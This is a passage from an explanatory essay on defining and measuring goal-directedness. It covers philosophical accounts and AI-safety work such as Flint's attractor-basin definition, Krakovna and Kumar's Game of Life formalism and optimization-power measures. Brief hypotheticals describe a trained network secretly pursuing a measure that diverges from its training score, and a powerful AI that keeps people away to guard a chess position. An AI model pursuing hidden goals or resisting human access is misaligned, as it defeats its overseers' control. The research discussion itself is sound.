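On this account, the cat's crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse that came out, giving chase if necessary. The account is still a reduction, because it doesn't mention goals or intentions, and Sommerhoff's and Nagel's definitions were already counterfactual.

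Appealing to suitable conditions helps with the cat more than with the patient. He would drink only if those conditions included a healthy cerebellum, which would change the system and not just its circumstances. The word "suitable" also needs limits. Otherwise, even a marble on the floor would count as directed at the bottom of any bowl, because it would roll there if someone put it on the bowl's side.

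### Salmon, shadows and cream

Tugby argues that the counterfactual reply faces problems already familiar from philosophical work on dispositions. A disposition is a tendency a thing can have without ever showing it, such as fragility or solubility. The simple analysis says that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Critics found three kinds of counterexample to analyses like this, and Tugby shows that each has a counterpart in the literature on goals, where it often appeared earlier.

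In the first kind of case, testing for the tendency removes it. C. B. Martin imagined a live electrical wire attached to a machine that cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but current would not flow if a conductor touched it. In Tugby's version, the cat has been waiting all afternoon for a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon as soon as one appeared. The cat would then lose interest and would not catch the mouse. Lowell Nissen had used a similar example against Nagel in 1981, in which a man really intends to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

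David Lewis repaired the analysis of dispositions by requiring that the internal property underlying the disposition stay fixed. Applied to the cat, the condition becomes that if a mouse came out, and the cat kept certain psychological and physical properties for long enough, it would catch the mouse. Tugby says little about which properties these are, but a reductionist has to specify them. If one of them is wanting the mouse, the definition is circular, because wanting the mouse is already having a goal. If it is a state of the cat's brain, the reductionist has to identify that state without describing it as the one that makes the cat hunt mice.

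Lewis's repair doesn't help when the tendency stays in place and something outside the system masks it. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods prevent the reaction without changing the uranium. Tugby adapts an example from Douglas Ehring to make the same point about goals. A bird of prey hunts where its prey casts unusual shadows. The shadows disorient the bird, so it misses its prey, even though nothing inside it has changed and it hunts as hard as any other.

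Woodfield proposed a repair on Braithwaite's behalf: the system would reach G if there were no obstacles. This requires a definition of "obstacle". A list would have to include shadows, salmon, fog, nets and indefinitely many other things. If an obstacle is instead anything that prevents G, the definition means only that the system would reach G unless something prevented it, which is true of everything. For example, a brick on a shelf would end up in the nearest river unless something prevented it. The lack of anyone to throw the brick would count as an obstacle, because Woodfield included missing conditions.

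In the third kind of counterexample, the right result occurs without the tendency. Lewis described a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes an annoying noise when struck. It would break if struck, but only because a man who hates the noise would come and tear it apart. Tugby treats Scheffler's cream as a case of the same kind, since the cat would behave as if cream had been its goal all along. In Ehring's original example, the bird aims to kill its prey but systematically wounds it instead, so everything it does or would do suggests that it aims to wound.

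### What a reductionist could say

Tugby thinks the record of counterfactual analyses is discouraging enough to justify looking for an alternative, though he doesn't claim to have shown that they must all fail. He favors the view that goal-directedness is a power, a real property that can't be reduced to counterfactuals. On this view, the counterfactuals are symptoms of the power. A power is directed at its outcome whether or not the outcome ever occurs, so a system's failure to reach its goal is no longer puzzling. Goal-directed powers would be the plastic and persistent powers of complex systems.

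This account handles the missing mouse well, but it doesn't answer Scheffler's question about the cream. The crouching cat has the power both to catch mice and to drink cream, and we still need to know which power the crouching belongs to. Tugby also acknowledges that his view may not accommodate impossible goals. Someone can try for years to build a perpetual-motion machine, but it is hard to see how anyone could have the power to do it.

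One of several reductionist answers comes from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, who analyze a disposition by the proportion of cases in which a thing would show it. Suppose that in 100 varied cases of a mouse coming out, the cat would catch it in 40, miss it in 55 and turn to salmon in 5. If 40 percent is enough, the cat is disposed to catch the mouse even though it sometimes turns to salmon. The bird among the shadows meets the standard if the cases include ordinary light but may not if they include only its own hunting ground, so someone still has to decide which cases count. Tugby notes that critics worry this analysis is trivial too, because it asks for a "suitable" proportion.

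Sommerhoff's directive correlation offers a better answer to the problem of the cream, because we can use it to examine what the crouching depends on rather than where it would lead. If the hole were a meter to the left, the cat would wait a meter to the left, where a mouse would come out. Moving the hole wouldn't change where the owner would put the cream, so the cat's position is correlated with the mouse's exit and not with the cream. This doesn't show whether the cat is after a mouse or a vole, but an experimenter could try both, and a cat that pounced equally on either might be hunting small mammals in general.

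The comparison with dispositions can also help the reductionist. Nobody has a flawless counterfactual definition of solubility, yet chemists don't find solubility mysterious. If goal-directedness is no more problematic than solubility, Nagel could be content. But whether he should be depends on what dispositions are. Some philosophers who believe in powers think that even salt's solubility is directed at an end. If they are right, reducing goals to dispositions doesn't get rid of ends. A reductionist would reply that salt doesn't aim to dissolve, just as a marble doesn't aim at the bottom of a bowl.

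### Mistakes and markers

Other recent work treats failure as the key to goal-directedness. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that all goal-directed actions can go well or badly. An action can be unreliable, inaccurate, badly timed or ineffective. They think biologists can study such mistakes without assuming that the organism is conscious or has intentions.

Hill and colleagues' main example is blood clotting, which an injury triggers indirectly. A damaged blood vessel exposes collagen, a large protein, and cell fragments called platelets respond to a short sequence of amino acids that repeats along it. They call this sequence a marker for the injury. Platelets may also come into contact with the sequence on a fatty plaque in an uncut artery, and a clot there can block the artery. The platelets respond to the same chemical in both cases, but only the response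 to the plaque is a mistake.

The empty mousehole is an ordinary case if the cat is responding to markers, here the hole and perhaps a smell, which usually go with mice but occasionally don't. But *Mistakes in action* counts something as a marker only if it stands for an object toward which the organism's behavior is already goal-directed. We therefore can't use the definition to determine whether platelets are directed at stopping blood loss or only at responding to that sequence. Hill and colleagues start with survival goals, such as adequate nutrition, on which they expect agreement. That is sensible in biology, but the reductionists wanted to infer the goal from the behavior.

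In 1984, Mohan Matthen and Edwin Levy raised autoimmune disease as an objection to Nagel. In such a disease, the immune system attacks the body's own cells, so Nagel seems forced to say that its goal is to destroy the body. Hill and colleagues answer that the goal is still to destroy infections, and that the attack is misdirected because the body's cells carry markers the immune system can't distinguish from those of an infection. To use this answer, Nagel would need a reason to prefer "destroys infections" to "destroys whatever carries these markers", since the second description fits the immune system's behavior in both health and disease.

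### What happens after a failure

Barandiaran and Rama make a similar objection to treating goals as attractors. They argue that an agent could then never fail, because whatever state it ended in would count as its goal, and that the main goal of every living thing would be to die. The first claim is too strong. In the example rule with $a = 1$, the value stayed wherever the last push left it, and none of those states was an attractor. The claim about death is harder to dismiss, because an organism reaches death from every starting state and doesn't leave it.

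On their own account, a goal-directed action must begin in relation to a goal, adjust to disturbances and obstacles along the way, and end in relation to that goal. If a walker happens on a 50-euro note, the walk wasn't directed at the note, but bending down to pick it up is. The agent should move on to something else once it succeeds, and if it fails, it should adjust its method, try a different one, or give up and perhaps serve some wider goal in another way. A broken washing machine that keeps repeating the same program does none of these things.

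These conditions suggest further tests for the cat, such as whether it tries another hole or gives up and goes to the kitchen. If the owner puts down cream and the cat drinks it and returns to the hole, it probably wasn't waiting for cream. If it drinks the cream and goes to sleep, perhaps any food would have satisfied it. A reductionist can use all these tests, since they concern only what the cat does, though Barandiaran and Rama would still tie success to self-maintenance.

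They apply their account to a mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant reaches for A. More trials at A make the mistake more likely.

Barandiaran and Rama take the infant's goal to be the toy. But infants who keep reaching toward A after the toy moves to B seem to be repeating a reach toward one side of the body, which suggests that the target is neither A nor the toy. If they go round to the other side of the table after the trials at A, so that left and right are reversed, they find the toy at B. Someone who moved only the toy and recorded only the reaches might conclude that the target was A, since the reaches wouldn't change. However, infants don't reliably make the mistake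 of choosing A when the task is only to look, and they stop making it at around 12 months. The toy is therefore a much better candidate for the target if the state space includes the eyes or the observation lasts a few more months.

### When a malfunction is stable

A convergence account, one that defines goals only by where a system ends up and returns to, can handle some errors easily. Suppose a ship's autopilot is set to steer due east, a heading of 90 degrees. If $h$ is the ship's true heading and the compass works, the autopilot follows the rule

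$$h_{\text{next}} = h - k\,(h - 90).$$

When a wave pushes the ship to 98 degrees, the account can call the extra 8 degrees an error, because the ship is on its way back to 90. Now suppose the compass, like the sensor in Bedau's thermostat, develops a fault and reads 6 degrees too low. The rule becomes

$$h_{\text{next}} = h - k\,\big((h - 6) - 90\big) = h - k\,(h - 96).$$

With $k = 0.5$, a ship that a wave has pushed to 104 degrees returns to 100, then 98, then 97. It is as stable as before, but around 96. Steering at 96 isn't a mistake whether we describe the ship by its true heading or by its compass reading. If we use the true heading, the fault has given the ship a new goal. If we use the compass reading, the goal is still 90, but it was always a compass reading, not a direction.

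A related difficulty arises when a system leaves its basin. If a huge wave capsizes the ship, then on this account it will no longer return to its heading. But the capsized ship may also be stable, settling back upside down after each smaller wave, so convergence alone doesn't explain why holding the heading is the goal and capsizing is a disaster.

A larger system can supply the missing standard. Suppose a navigator takes a position from the stars every night, notices that the ship is drifting south of its course, and resets the autopilot to 84. The true heading goes back to 90. The ship and navigator together recover from the compass fault much as the autopilot alone recovers from a wave, so for the larger system the heading of 96 was a temporary departure from 90. Ashby's homeostat did something similar when it found new settings after he reversed a connection. On a pure convergence account,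 then, a malfunction counts as a mistake if something within the system would correct it. If nothing would, the stable malfunction counts as a new goal, as with a ship that has no navigator or a robot that has learned to drive to the blue wall instead of the dock.

Anyone who finds that unacceptable needs a standard other than convergence. It could come from the system's history, its designer, or what its other parts depend on. It could also be stored in the system now, in which case goal-directedness would still depend on how the system is currently organized. Young male zebra finches practice their song thousands of times, and Hill and colleagues report that certain neurons are more active when an attempt comes closer to the father's song. A finch that never got the song right would still have a stored standard, as would the patient if his brain represents the glass at his mouth. But a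 stored standard needs interpreting too. The autopilot's setting is 90 throughout, and that number could refer to a compass reading or a direction across the sea.

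## How does the attractor-basin definition of an optimizing system work?

An autopilot's setting is easy to find, but nobody may know whether a program produced by machine learning has one. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan raised this worry in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. Suppose engineers select a neural network because it scores well in some environment. Unknown to them, the network might choose its actions by a different measure, which has agreed with the score so far but will diverge from it once the network is in use. Filan wanted a definition of optimization that someone could check against a program's source code before running it.

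Under many definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle cap then counts as an optimizer because it keeps far more water in the bottle, although it is only a rigid piece of plastic. Filan got this example from a conversation with another researcher, Abram Demski. He admitted that it wasn't very compelling, because a defender of such a definition could say that "rigid object" is a simpler description of the cap than "optimizer".

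That reply doesn't work for his other example, his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. If it stopped working, he couldn't earn money, and almost no other way it could behave would make him richer. The comparison therefore implies that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

Filan later pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the comparison also leaves out real optimizers. The title refers to thought experiments in which a person seems responsible for an act although she couldn't have done otherwise. Suppose a navigator steers a ship into port while her deputy stands ready to take over and steer just as well. The ship would have arrived without her, so the comparison doesn't count her as an optimizer.

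### One physical system

Filan thought a better definition would have to refer to the algorithm's internal details. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint instead asked how the whole physical system behaves, including whatever acts and whatever it acts on. He no longer asked which part of the world does the optimizing.

On his definition, an optimizing system tends to move into a set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It also keeps this tendency, toward the same targets, when something disturbs it on the way. With $B$ for the basin, $G$ for the target set and $T$ for the rule that takes the system one step forward, there are three conditions:

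1. $G$ lies inside $B$ and is smaller than $B$.
2. From any $x$ in $B$, the sequence $T(x), T^2(x), T^3(x), \ldots$ moves into $G$.
3. The sequence still moves into $G$ after a disturbance of some class.

In one version of Flint's definition, the target set only has to be smaller than the basin, so a target of 99 states in a basin of 100 would qualify. Elsewhere, Flint requires the target set to be "small" but doesn't say how small.

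His example of a house shows why he considers the whole system. A sealed chamber contains a building crew with good reason to work, along with food, beds, lighting, materials and a blueprint. Left alone, the contents of the chamber tend toward a house that matches the blueprint. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the crew rebuilds it the next day. Neither the materials nor the crew alone has this tendency. Considering the whole system also means we don't have to decide whether the builders, their foreman or the blueprint is "the optimizer".

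Flint similarly treats a person, the person's liver and the surrounding economy as a single optimizing system whose target is a high bank balance. He thinks asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

In the discussion under *The ground of optimization*, Filan replied that his liver is clearly an optimizer, since it helps keep his body stable, and clearly not an optimizer of his income. We can get both answers by choosing suitable disturbances. If his blood sugar drops, his liver releases more sugar and the level recovers. If his employer cuts his pay, his liver carries on as before, and anything that restores his income does so through some other mechanism. Flint's test therefore seems to work on the liver, although he is probably right that it won't work on every part of a system.

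The attractor-basin definition still doesn't give Filan what he originally wanted, because it concerns what a system would do from many starting states, which is rarely obvious from its source code. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that he knew of no adequate definition that refers to a system's mechanism.

### Finding the square root of two

*The ground of optimization* introduces the idea with a short program that finds $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4142, by minimizing

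$$f(x) = (x^2 - 2)^2.$$

This function is zero when $x^2 = 2$ and positive everywhere else. The program uses gradient descent, which means that it repeatedly calculates the slope of $f$ at the current estimate and moves the estimate a little way downhill. The slope is $4x(x^2 - 2)$. If each move is 0.05 times the slope, the rule is

$$x_{\text{next}} = x - 0.05 \cdot 4x(x^2 - 2) = 1.4x - 0.2x^3.$$

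The table shows two runs from 1. In one of them, someone overwrites the estimate with 0.5 after step 3.

| Step | Left alone | Overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 1 | 1.2000 | 1.2000 |
| 2 | 1.3344 | 1.3344 |
| 3 | 1.3929 | 1.3929, then 0.5000 |
| 4 | 1.4096 | 0.6750 |
| 5 | 1.4133 | 0.8835 |
| 6 | 1.4140 | 1.0990 |
| 8 | 1.4142 | 1.3697 |
| 10 | 1.4142 | 1.4120 |
| 12 | 1.4142 | 1.4141 |

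The interference delays the answer but doesn't change it. Flint points out that this is unusual for software. If someone overwrites a variable while a web server is handling a request, the server will probably crash or send the wrong page, unless it never uses that variable again.

He also says that the initial guess can be any number, which isn't true for a fixed step size. With a step size of 0.05, every initial guess between 0 and $\sqrt{7}$ (about 2.65) leads to $\sqrt{2}$. A guess of 0 stays there because the slope is zero. From 3, the estimate jumps to −1.2 and then settles at $-\sqrt{2}$. From 4, it goes to −7.2, then to about 65, and keeps growing in size.

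A smaller step size widens the range but doesn't remove the limit. For a step size $s$, the run diverges from any start with $x^2 > 2 + 1/(2s)$, because each new estimate is then farther from zero than the last. The limit is about 3.46 for $s = 0.05$ and about 7.21 for $s = 0.01$. If $s$ is above 1/8, the run doesn't settle at $\sqrt{2}$ even from nearby starts.

Overwriting the estimate with 3 halfway through sends the run to $-\sqrt{2}$. The system has failed to recover if the target is the positive square root, but it has recovered if the target is any minimum of $f$, because $f$ is also zero at $-\sqrt{2}$.

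Flint insists that the configurations are arrangements of the computer's atoms, not values of $x$. If they were values of $x$, we would be studying a number that something outside the system changes. The physical system can recover from changes to the memory cells that hold the estimate, but changing a single bit of the program may stop it permanently.

### What the definition includes and excludes

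A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimizing system, and a marble in a bowl would qualify for the same reasons. Flint therefore accepts the conclusion Bedau tried to avoid, but he calls the ball a weak case. It recovers only from changes to its position and velocity, and it wouldn't roll back if someone made it into a cube. With a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also recover from a barrier across the slope, because the robot lifts the ball over it. Flint sees a continuous range from the ball alone to the ball with a capable robot.

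A tree qualifies more easily. Flint imagines one in a sealed region 100 meters on each side. The target set contains every arrangement of atoms in which the tree is fully grown, however its branches divide. The basin contains every arrangement with a living tree or a viable seed. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree still reaches the target set, but in a different arrangement. Many broadleaf trees grow a new trunk after someone cuts them down.

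Billiard balls in motion aren't an optimizing system, because moving one usually changes where they all come to rest, and they don't tend toward any particular arrangement.

Flint is inconsistent about satellites. He first says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a push puts it into a different orbit and it doesn't tend to return. Later he gives an orbiting satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that a system settles into, and treats the loop as a target set. His first answer is correct for an ideal orbit. Nearby trajectories converge on a limit cycle, as when the pendulum of a spring-driven clock returns to its regular swing after a small push. An ideal satellite instead stays in whatever orbit the last push gave it, like the example rule with $a = 1$.

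A reader of the essay observed that thin air slows real satellites in low orbits, so they tend toward a target of burnt wreckage on the ground. If we add thrusters that keep a satellite in its orbit, the orbit becomes the target and the air becomes a disturbance.

A bottle with a cap isn't an optimizing system because its target set, the states with all the water inside the bottle, is the same as its basin. If a water molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. The same reader objected that Flint had chosen to make the two sets equal. She imagined a sealed room and a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. Given enough time, every water molecule in the room would end up in the bottle, so this bottle should qualify. Defining the basin as *all* the states from which the system reaches its target resolves her objection, because the basin then includes states with water anywhere in the room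 for her cap, but only states with all the water already inside for an ordinary cap.

Flint says the universe is not an optimizing system, or is an extremely weak one, because its target set takes up nearly the whole basin of attraction. The universe tends toward maximum disorder, but almost every possible arrangement of its matter is already close to a uniform gas, and arrangements with stars and galaxies are rare.

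Another reader argued that entropy, roughly the number of microscopic arrangements that fit a given overall description, makes the definition inapplicable to *any* closed physical system. As far as we know, two different states of a closed system never evolve into the same later state. If the valley and ball can start in a million microscopic arrangements, they can also end in a million, all with the ball at the bottom but each with its energy spread through the ground as heat in a different way. The target set therefore can't contain fewer arrangements of atoms than the basin, and is smaller only if we ignore the heat and count positions of the ball.

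Flint's definition calls for comparing the full-grown tree with the basin, but he compares it with all the ways its atoms could be arranged, most of which contain no tree. He can answer the objection by using a coarser description, but only by giving up describing systems by their atoms. He does discuss the related problem that everything in a sealed chamber eventually runs down, and suggests either assuming an outside power supply or requiring the system to reach its target only up to some time $T$.

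### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects.

**Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from, and how large they can be. A cat is much more robust than a marble. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another street, but not if someone scrambles the part of its memory that holds critical code.

**Duality** is how clearly a system divides into an engine that optimizes and an object that it works on. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is the engine and the vase is the object. A tree doesn't divide clearly, because even its DNA is hard to single out as the engine. Nearly every cell has a copy, and the DNA can do nothing without the cell's machinery and the tree's supply of water and sugar.

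Flint notes that in systems with high duality, the engine is often fragile. For example, a robot can cope with a vase in an unexpected place but not with a cut in its own wiring. A reader pointed out that fragility is a poor way to identify an engine, because a well-designed AI system would keep working when one of its servers failed. Flint agreed that we can't use duality to tell whether a system contains something like an AI.

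**Retargetability** is how small a change can give a system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot carry the vase somewhere else, and flipping one sign in its code might make a robot push a ball to the highest point of a valley instead of the lowest. Without a robot, the ball would get a new resting place only if someone reshaped the valley. Flint places the tree between the robot and the ball, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

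Retargetability also separates the marble from the puck with a camera and fans, which obeys the same equation. Changing the two stored coordinates of the cross sends the puck to another part of the table, whereas redirecting the marble requires replacing or moving the bowl. The two systems can therefore have identical basins and paths but differ in whether a small change to the system would move its target. Someone who is sure that only the puck has a goal could cite this difference, which doesn't depend on history or value. But a tree and a very stubborn person are hard to retarget, so if either has a goal, retargetability can't be necessary for having one.

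### Does the definition need to mention disturbances?

A review posted under *The ground of optimization* calls the definition's mention of disturbances redundant, because every state in the basin leads to the target. This is correct for a single push but not for one that continues. If something adds 0.1 to the estimate at every step of the square-root run, the estimate settles at about 1.526. The basin extends to 2.65, so no single push comes close to taking the estimate out of it, but together the pushes keep it from settling at $\sqrt{2}$.

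Flint could reply that his systems are closed, so any source of repeated disturbance must be inside them. Suppose a vandal in the sealed chamber knocks down a wall every night. The crew may then never finish the house, and in that case the starting states that include the vandal lie outside the basin. This makes the definition's clause about perturbations redundant again, but we can then find out how robust the crew is only by checking which starting states, with and without vandals, lead to a finished house.

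Heim and Spröwitz (2018) argue in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* that the size of a basin can also be a poor guide to the robustness of walking and running machines. Most studies of simple models measure the basin of a gait that the legs maintain without control. Heim and Spröwitz instead measure sets of states and actions that allow for a robust controller, before anyone has designed the controller or chosen its objective. A runner who trips may be far outside the basin of her relaxed stride and still avoid falling by taking a quick step. Their measure describes what a body makes possible, whereas Flint's basin also depends on the particular way the body is controlled.

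### Goals without a path or an endpoint

Some programs solve an optimization problem without improving an answer step by step. To minimize $(x - 3)^2$, for example, a program can calculate the slope, $2(x - 3)$, set it to zero and solve for $x = 3$. The program has no intermediate estimate that a disturbance could push off course. One reader thought that a definition of optimization should include such a program, since the problem is defined without reference to time.

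If the program counts as moving the computer from a basin to a target because its output register may contain anything at the start and contains 3 at the end, then so does almost any program with a fixed output, such as one that sets a variable to zero. In the discussion under *The ground of optimization*, Flint conceded that his term doesn't match ordinary usage. He was interested in error correction. If a bit flips during Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving equations in a fixed series of steps, the error remains and may grow, whereas many iterative methods remove it. The concession matters for AI because a feed-forward network also turns an input into an output in a fixed series of steps.

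Other goals have no final state. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will try to go faster however fast she is already going, so no set of speeds is her target. The same is true of Flint's own example of a person who works to make money, since, as he notes, the bank balance has no upper limit.

Several readers suggested replacing the target set with an ordering of states from worse to better and requiring the system to keep moving up. Flint worried that every system would then qualify, because we can always rank states in the order the system visits them. He came to think that an ordering might work if the definition also measured how tightly the ordering constrained the system.

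*Optimization*, a page by the agent-theory research group Dovetail, calls something an optimizing system if its trajectory goes up a *given* ordering of states. An observer who has to name the ordering beforehand can't adjust it afterward to fit what happened. A companion page, *Defining optimization*, accepts that simple systems with attractors are optimizers, though boring ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class. It also says that the field has no accepted formal definition.

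We can still handle many of these cases with target sets. For the traveler, the sets could be "at least 50 km/h", "at least 100 km/h" and so on. If she gets into each set her car can reach, and returns to it after something slows her down, she is directed at speed in a sense that Flint's definition already covers.

### Guarding what is already there

Requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin excludes the bottle cap, but it also seems to exclude some systems that are good at protecting a target state. One reader imagined a powerful AI system whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which loses interest once anyone moves a piece. It never restores the position, so its basin for "the pieces are in position" is no larger than the target set. Yet it might go to great lengths to keep people away from the board.

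A fuller description of the states solves this. Suppose an intruder walks toward the board. If the guard stops him, the system moves from "position intact, intruder near" to "position intact, intruder gone". The target set can then be the states with an intact position and no threat, and the basin also includes states with threats the guard can handle.

In the discussion of Filan's post, a reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that had its own manufacturing equipment and was determined to stay on its bottle. An ordinary cap also keeps the water in, but it does nothing when a hand reaches for it. The superintelligent cap would keep the water in under a far wider range of attacks.

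### Optimization and agency

The review under *The ground of optimization* also argues that the definition leaves out learning, which is what distinguishes agents. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. If learning isn't required, the reviewer says, the dangers of "optimization" include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies than the dangers of AI do.

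Flint agreed that a galaxy qualifies as an optimizing system if a black hole at its center will eventually swallow the rest of it, and said that his definition was therefore not yet a good account of what an agent is.

Another reader built on this by defining a *task* as an environment together with a target set. An object solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system with that target. The more tasks an object can solve, and the more varied they are, the more general its intelligence. A ball solves very few tasks, while a person can solve many, such as building a house on different sites and cooking dinner.

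This answers much of the objection about learning, because we can put the same object, unchanged, into environments it has no information about. But, as Flint noticed, someone has to give the object its target. A robot with new coordinates in its memory is, strictly speaking, a different object, so its generality depends on its retargetability.

### A version in the Game of Life

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar made two of Flint's measures more precise in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). The Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, is played on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The grid has no built-in boundary between an agent and its surroundings, which makes it a good place to test a definition that starts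 from the whole system.

Krakovna and Kumar represent an agent by a pattern $p$ with finitely many live cells, and its surroundings by another pattern $c$, the context. They combine the two by cutting a hole in $c$ and putting $p$ into it, and write the result as $c(p)$. A target $P$ is a set of patterns of the whole grid. Then $p$ is *robust* for $P$ within a set of contexts $C$ if, for every $c$ in $C$, the grid that starts as $c(p)$ is in $P$ at some step. The basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this is true:

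$$B(p, P) = \{\, c : T^n(c(p)) \in P \text{ for some } n \geq 0 \,\}.$$

This is nearly the same as Braithwaite's variancy, with contexts in place of field conditions.

Krakovna and Kumar's main example is the eater, a small pattern that can absorb a glider, which is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. If the context contains only gliders traveling toward the eater, the grid eventually contains nothing but the eater. They compare the eater with the ball in a valley. They compare a glider with a satellite, because a glider that has been redirected doesn't return to its old course. They compare a block, a square of four live cells that never changes, with the bottle cap.

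In this version, disturbances are part of the context. A glider that will hit the pattern after 1,000 steps is already somewhere on the grid at the start. A context can also contain a glider gun, which fires gliders forever, so the definition covers lasting disturbances as well as single ones. But a system only has to achieve its target at some step, and it may leave afterward. Krakovna and Kumar also define a stricter condition, which requires the grid to enter the target and stay there.

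A pattern is *retargetable* for a set of possible goals if there is one set of contexts in which, for each goal, some small change makes the pattern robust for that goal. Rotating a glider gun, for example, retargets it to send gliders into a different quarter of the grid. If a pattern works as a computer, changing its input can retarget it.

Krakovna and Kumar suspect that a system may have difficulty being both robust and retargetable. If a small change to the input gives the computer a new goal, a stray glider that hits the input can also change the goal. The same would apply to a robot whose target is a few numbers in its memory, since a fault could change those numbers as easily as the owner could.

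They did not settle how to measure size, although "small change", "small target" and "large set of contexts" all depend on it. An early version of their post counted the empty grid as an optimizing system, because some scattered live cells die out and leave it empty again. They withdrew the example when they realized that, by the same reasoning, every finite pattern would count. A live cell added far from the rest of a pattern dies at the next step, so any finite pattern "recovers" from it. They considered measuring a target set by the number of patterns in it, by how many live cells those patterns have, or by the length of the shortest program that describes the set, but found no option that was clearly correct.

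## Can goal-directedness be measured without an observer's choices?

Any definition that asks for a small target and a large basin invites the question of how small and how large. The most direct answer compares the two sets. If a system moves from a basin $B$ into a target set $G$, and both contain finitely many states, its score in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{|B|}{|G|},$$

where the bars stand for the number of states in a set. Each bit halves the range of states in which the system could be. A target of 1 state in a basin of 16 scores 4 bits. A target of 99 states in a basin of 100, which one version of Flint's definition would allow, scores about 0.01. A bottle with its cap on scores zero, because its target is its whole basin.

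### One machine with four scores

Suppose a storage carousel has 16 positions, and a motor returns it to position 0 from wherever a worker leaves it. The carousel also has ten indicator lights, which its controller switches off at every step. A nearby wall has ten light switches that the carousel doesn't affect. Counting either set of ten as part of the system multiplies the number of states by 1,024, so the score depends on which variables an observer includes.

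| What the observer records | States in the basin | States in the target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 16 positions | 16 | 1 | 4 bits |
| Positions and indicator lights | 16,384 | 1 | 14 bits |
| Positions and wall switches | 16,384 | 1,024 | 4 bits |
| Only which quarter of the circle the carousel is in | 4 | 1 | 2 bits |

A reader of Flint's essay noticed that adding dummy variables that always go to zero can make a basin as large as you like while the target stays the same size. A carousel that clears ten lights as well as turning can fairly be said to do more, but almost every physical object has variables like these. A knock makes a stone vibrate in many ways at once, and friction soon stops all of them. Recording ten of these vibrations as present or absent would add 10 bits to the stone's score.

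When a variable is continuous and the score compares lengths, the score also depends on the scale used to measure the variable. Suppose a controller brings the water in an aquarium to a pH between 7 and 8 from anywhere between 5 and 9. The basin is 4 pH units long and the target is 1, so the controller scores 2 bits. But pH is a logarithmic scale for the concentration of hydrogen ions. If we measure concentration instead, the basin is about 111 times as long as the target, and the same controller scores 6.8 bits.

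### Improbable outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, based a score on the outcome that a process achieves. His measure needs a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better, and a way of counting or weighting the possible outcomes. For an outcome $x$,

$$\text{power}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}.$$

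Getting the second-best outcome of eight therefore scores 2 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several such proposals and replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of doing at least this well if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

Someone has to supply that default. A commenter on the review pointed out that getting a taco is likely in Berkeley and unlikely in a desert, and thought finding the right default was essentially the whole problem. The commenter also imagined two adjacent buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores are vastly different.

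The preference ordering is a bigger difficulty, because an observer can choose it after seeing the outcome. If an observer tosses a coin 30 times and puts the resulting string at the top of the ordering, the coin scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky answered that attributing a goal to a system has to shorten the overall description of what happens. Specifying the coin's string as its goal takes about 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter. Attributing a goal to a coin that always lands heads doesn't help either, because "it always lands heads" is a simpler description.

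Yudkowsky called this kind of criterion epistemic. By his standard, whether it is worth describing someone as having goals depends partly on who is describing her. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain as moving parts might never need to mention the person's goals. A reader added that a high score can be evidence that no optimizer was present. If any optimizer would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result suggests that none was at work, even though chance alone would produce a result that good only about once in 1,000 tries.

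A ranking also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looked for a measure that uses utilities, numbers that express such differences, and found none satisfactory. One candidate measures utility from the worst outcome and calculates the share of the default expected total that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If four equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best one supplies half of the total, so achieving it scores 1 bit. Adding an outcome worth −1,000 that never happens reduces that share to about a quarter (1,003 out of 4,006) and raises the score to nearly 2 bits. Doubling all the utilities doubles another candidate's score, although it changes no preference.

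One can avoid preferences by measuring persistence and plasticity in organisms, as Lee and McShea set out to do in 2020. For example, if a homing pigeon gets back on course after 18 of 20 gusts, one could score its persistence as 0.9. That score still depends on a target, here the pigeon's loft, and on the strength of the gusts.

### How well a goal predicts a policy

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) asked how much better we can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function. They took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior.

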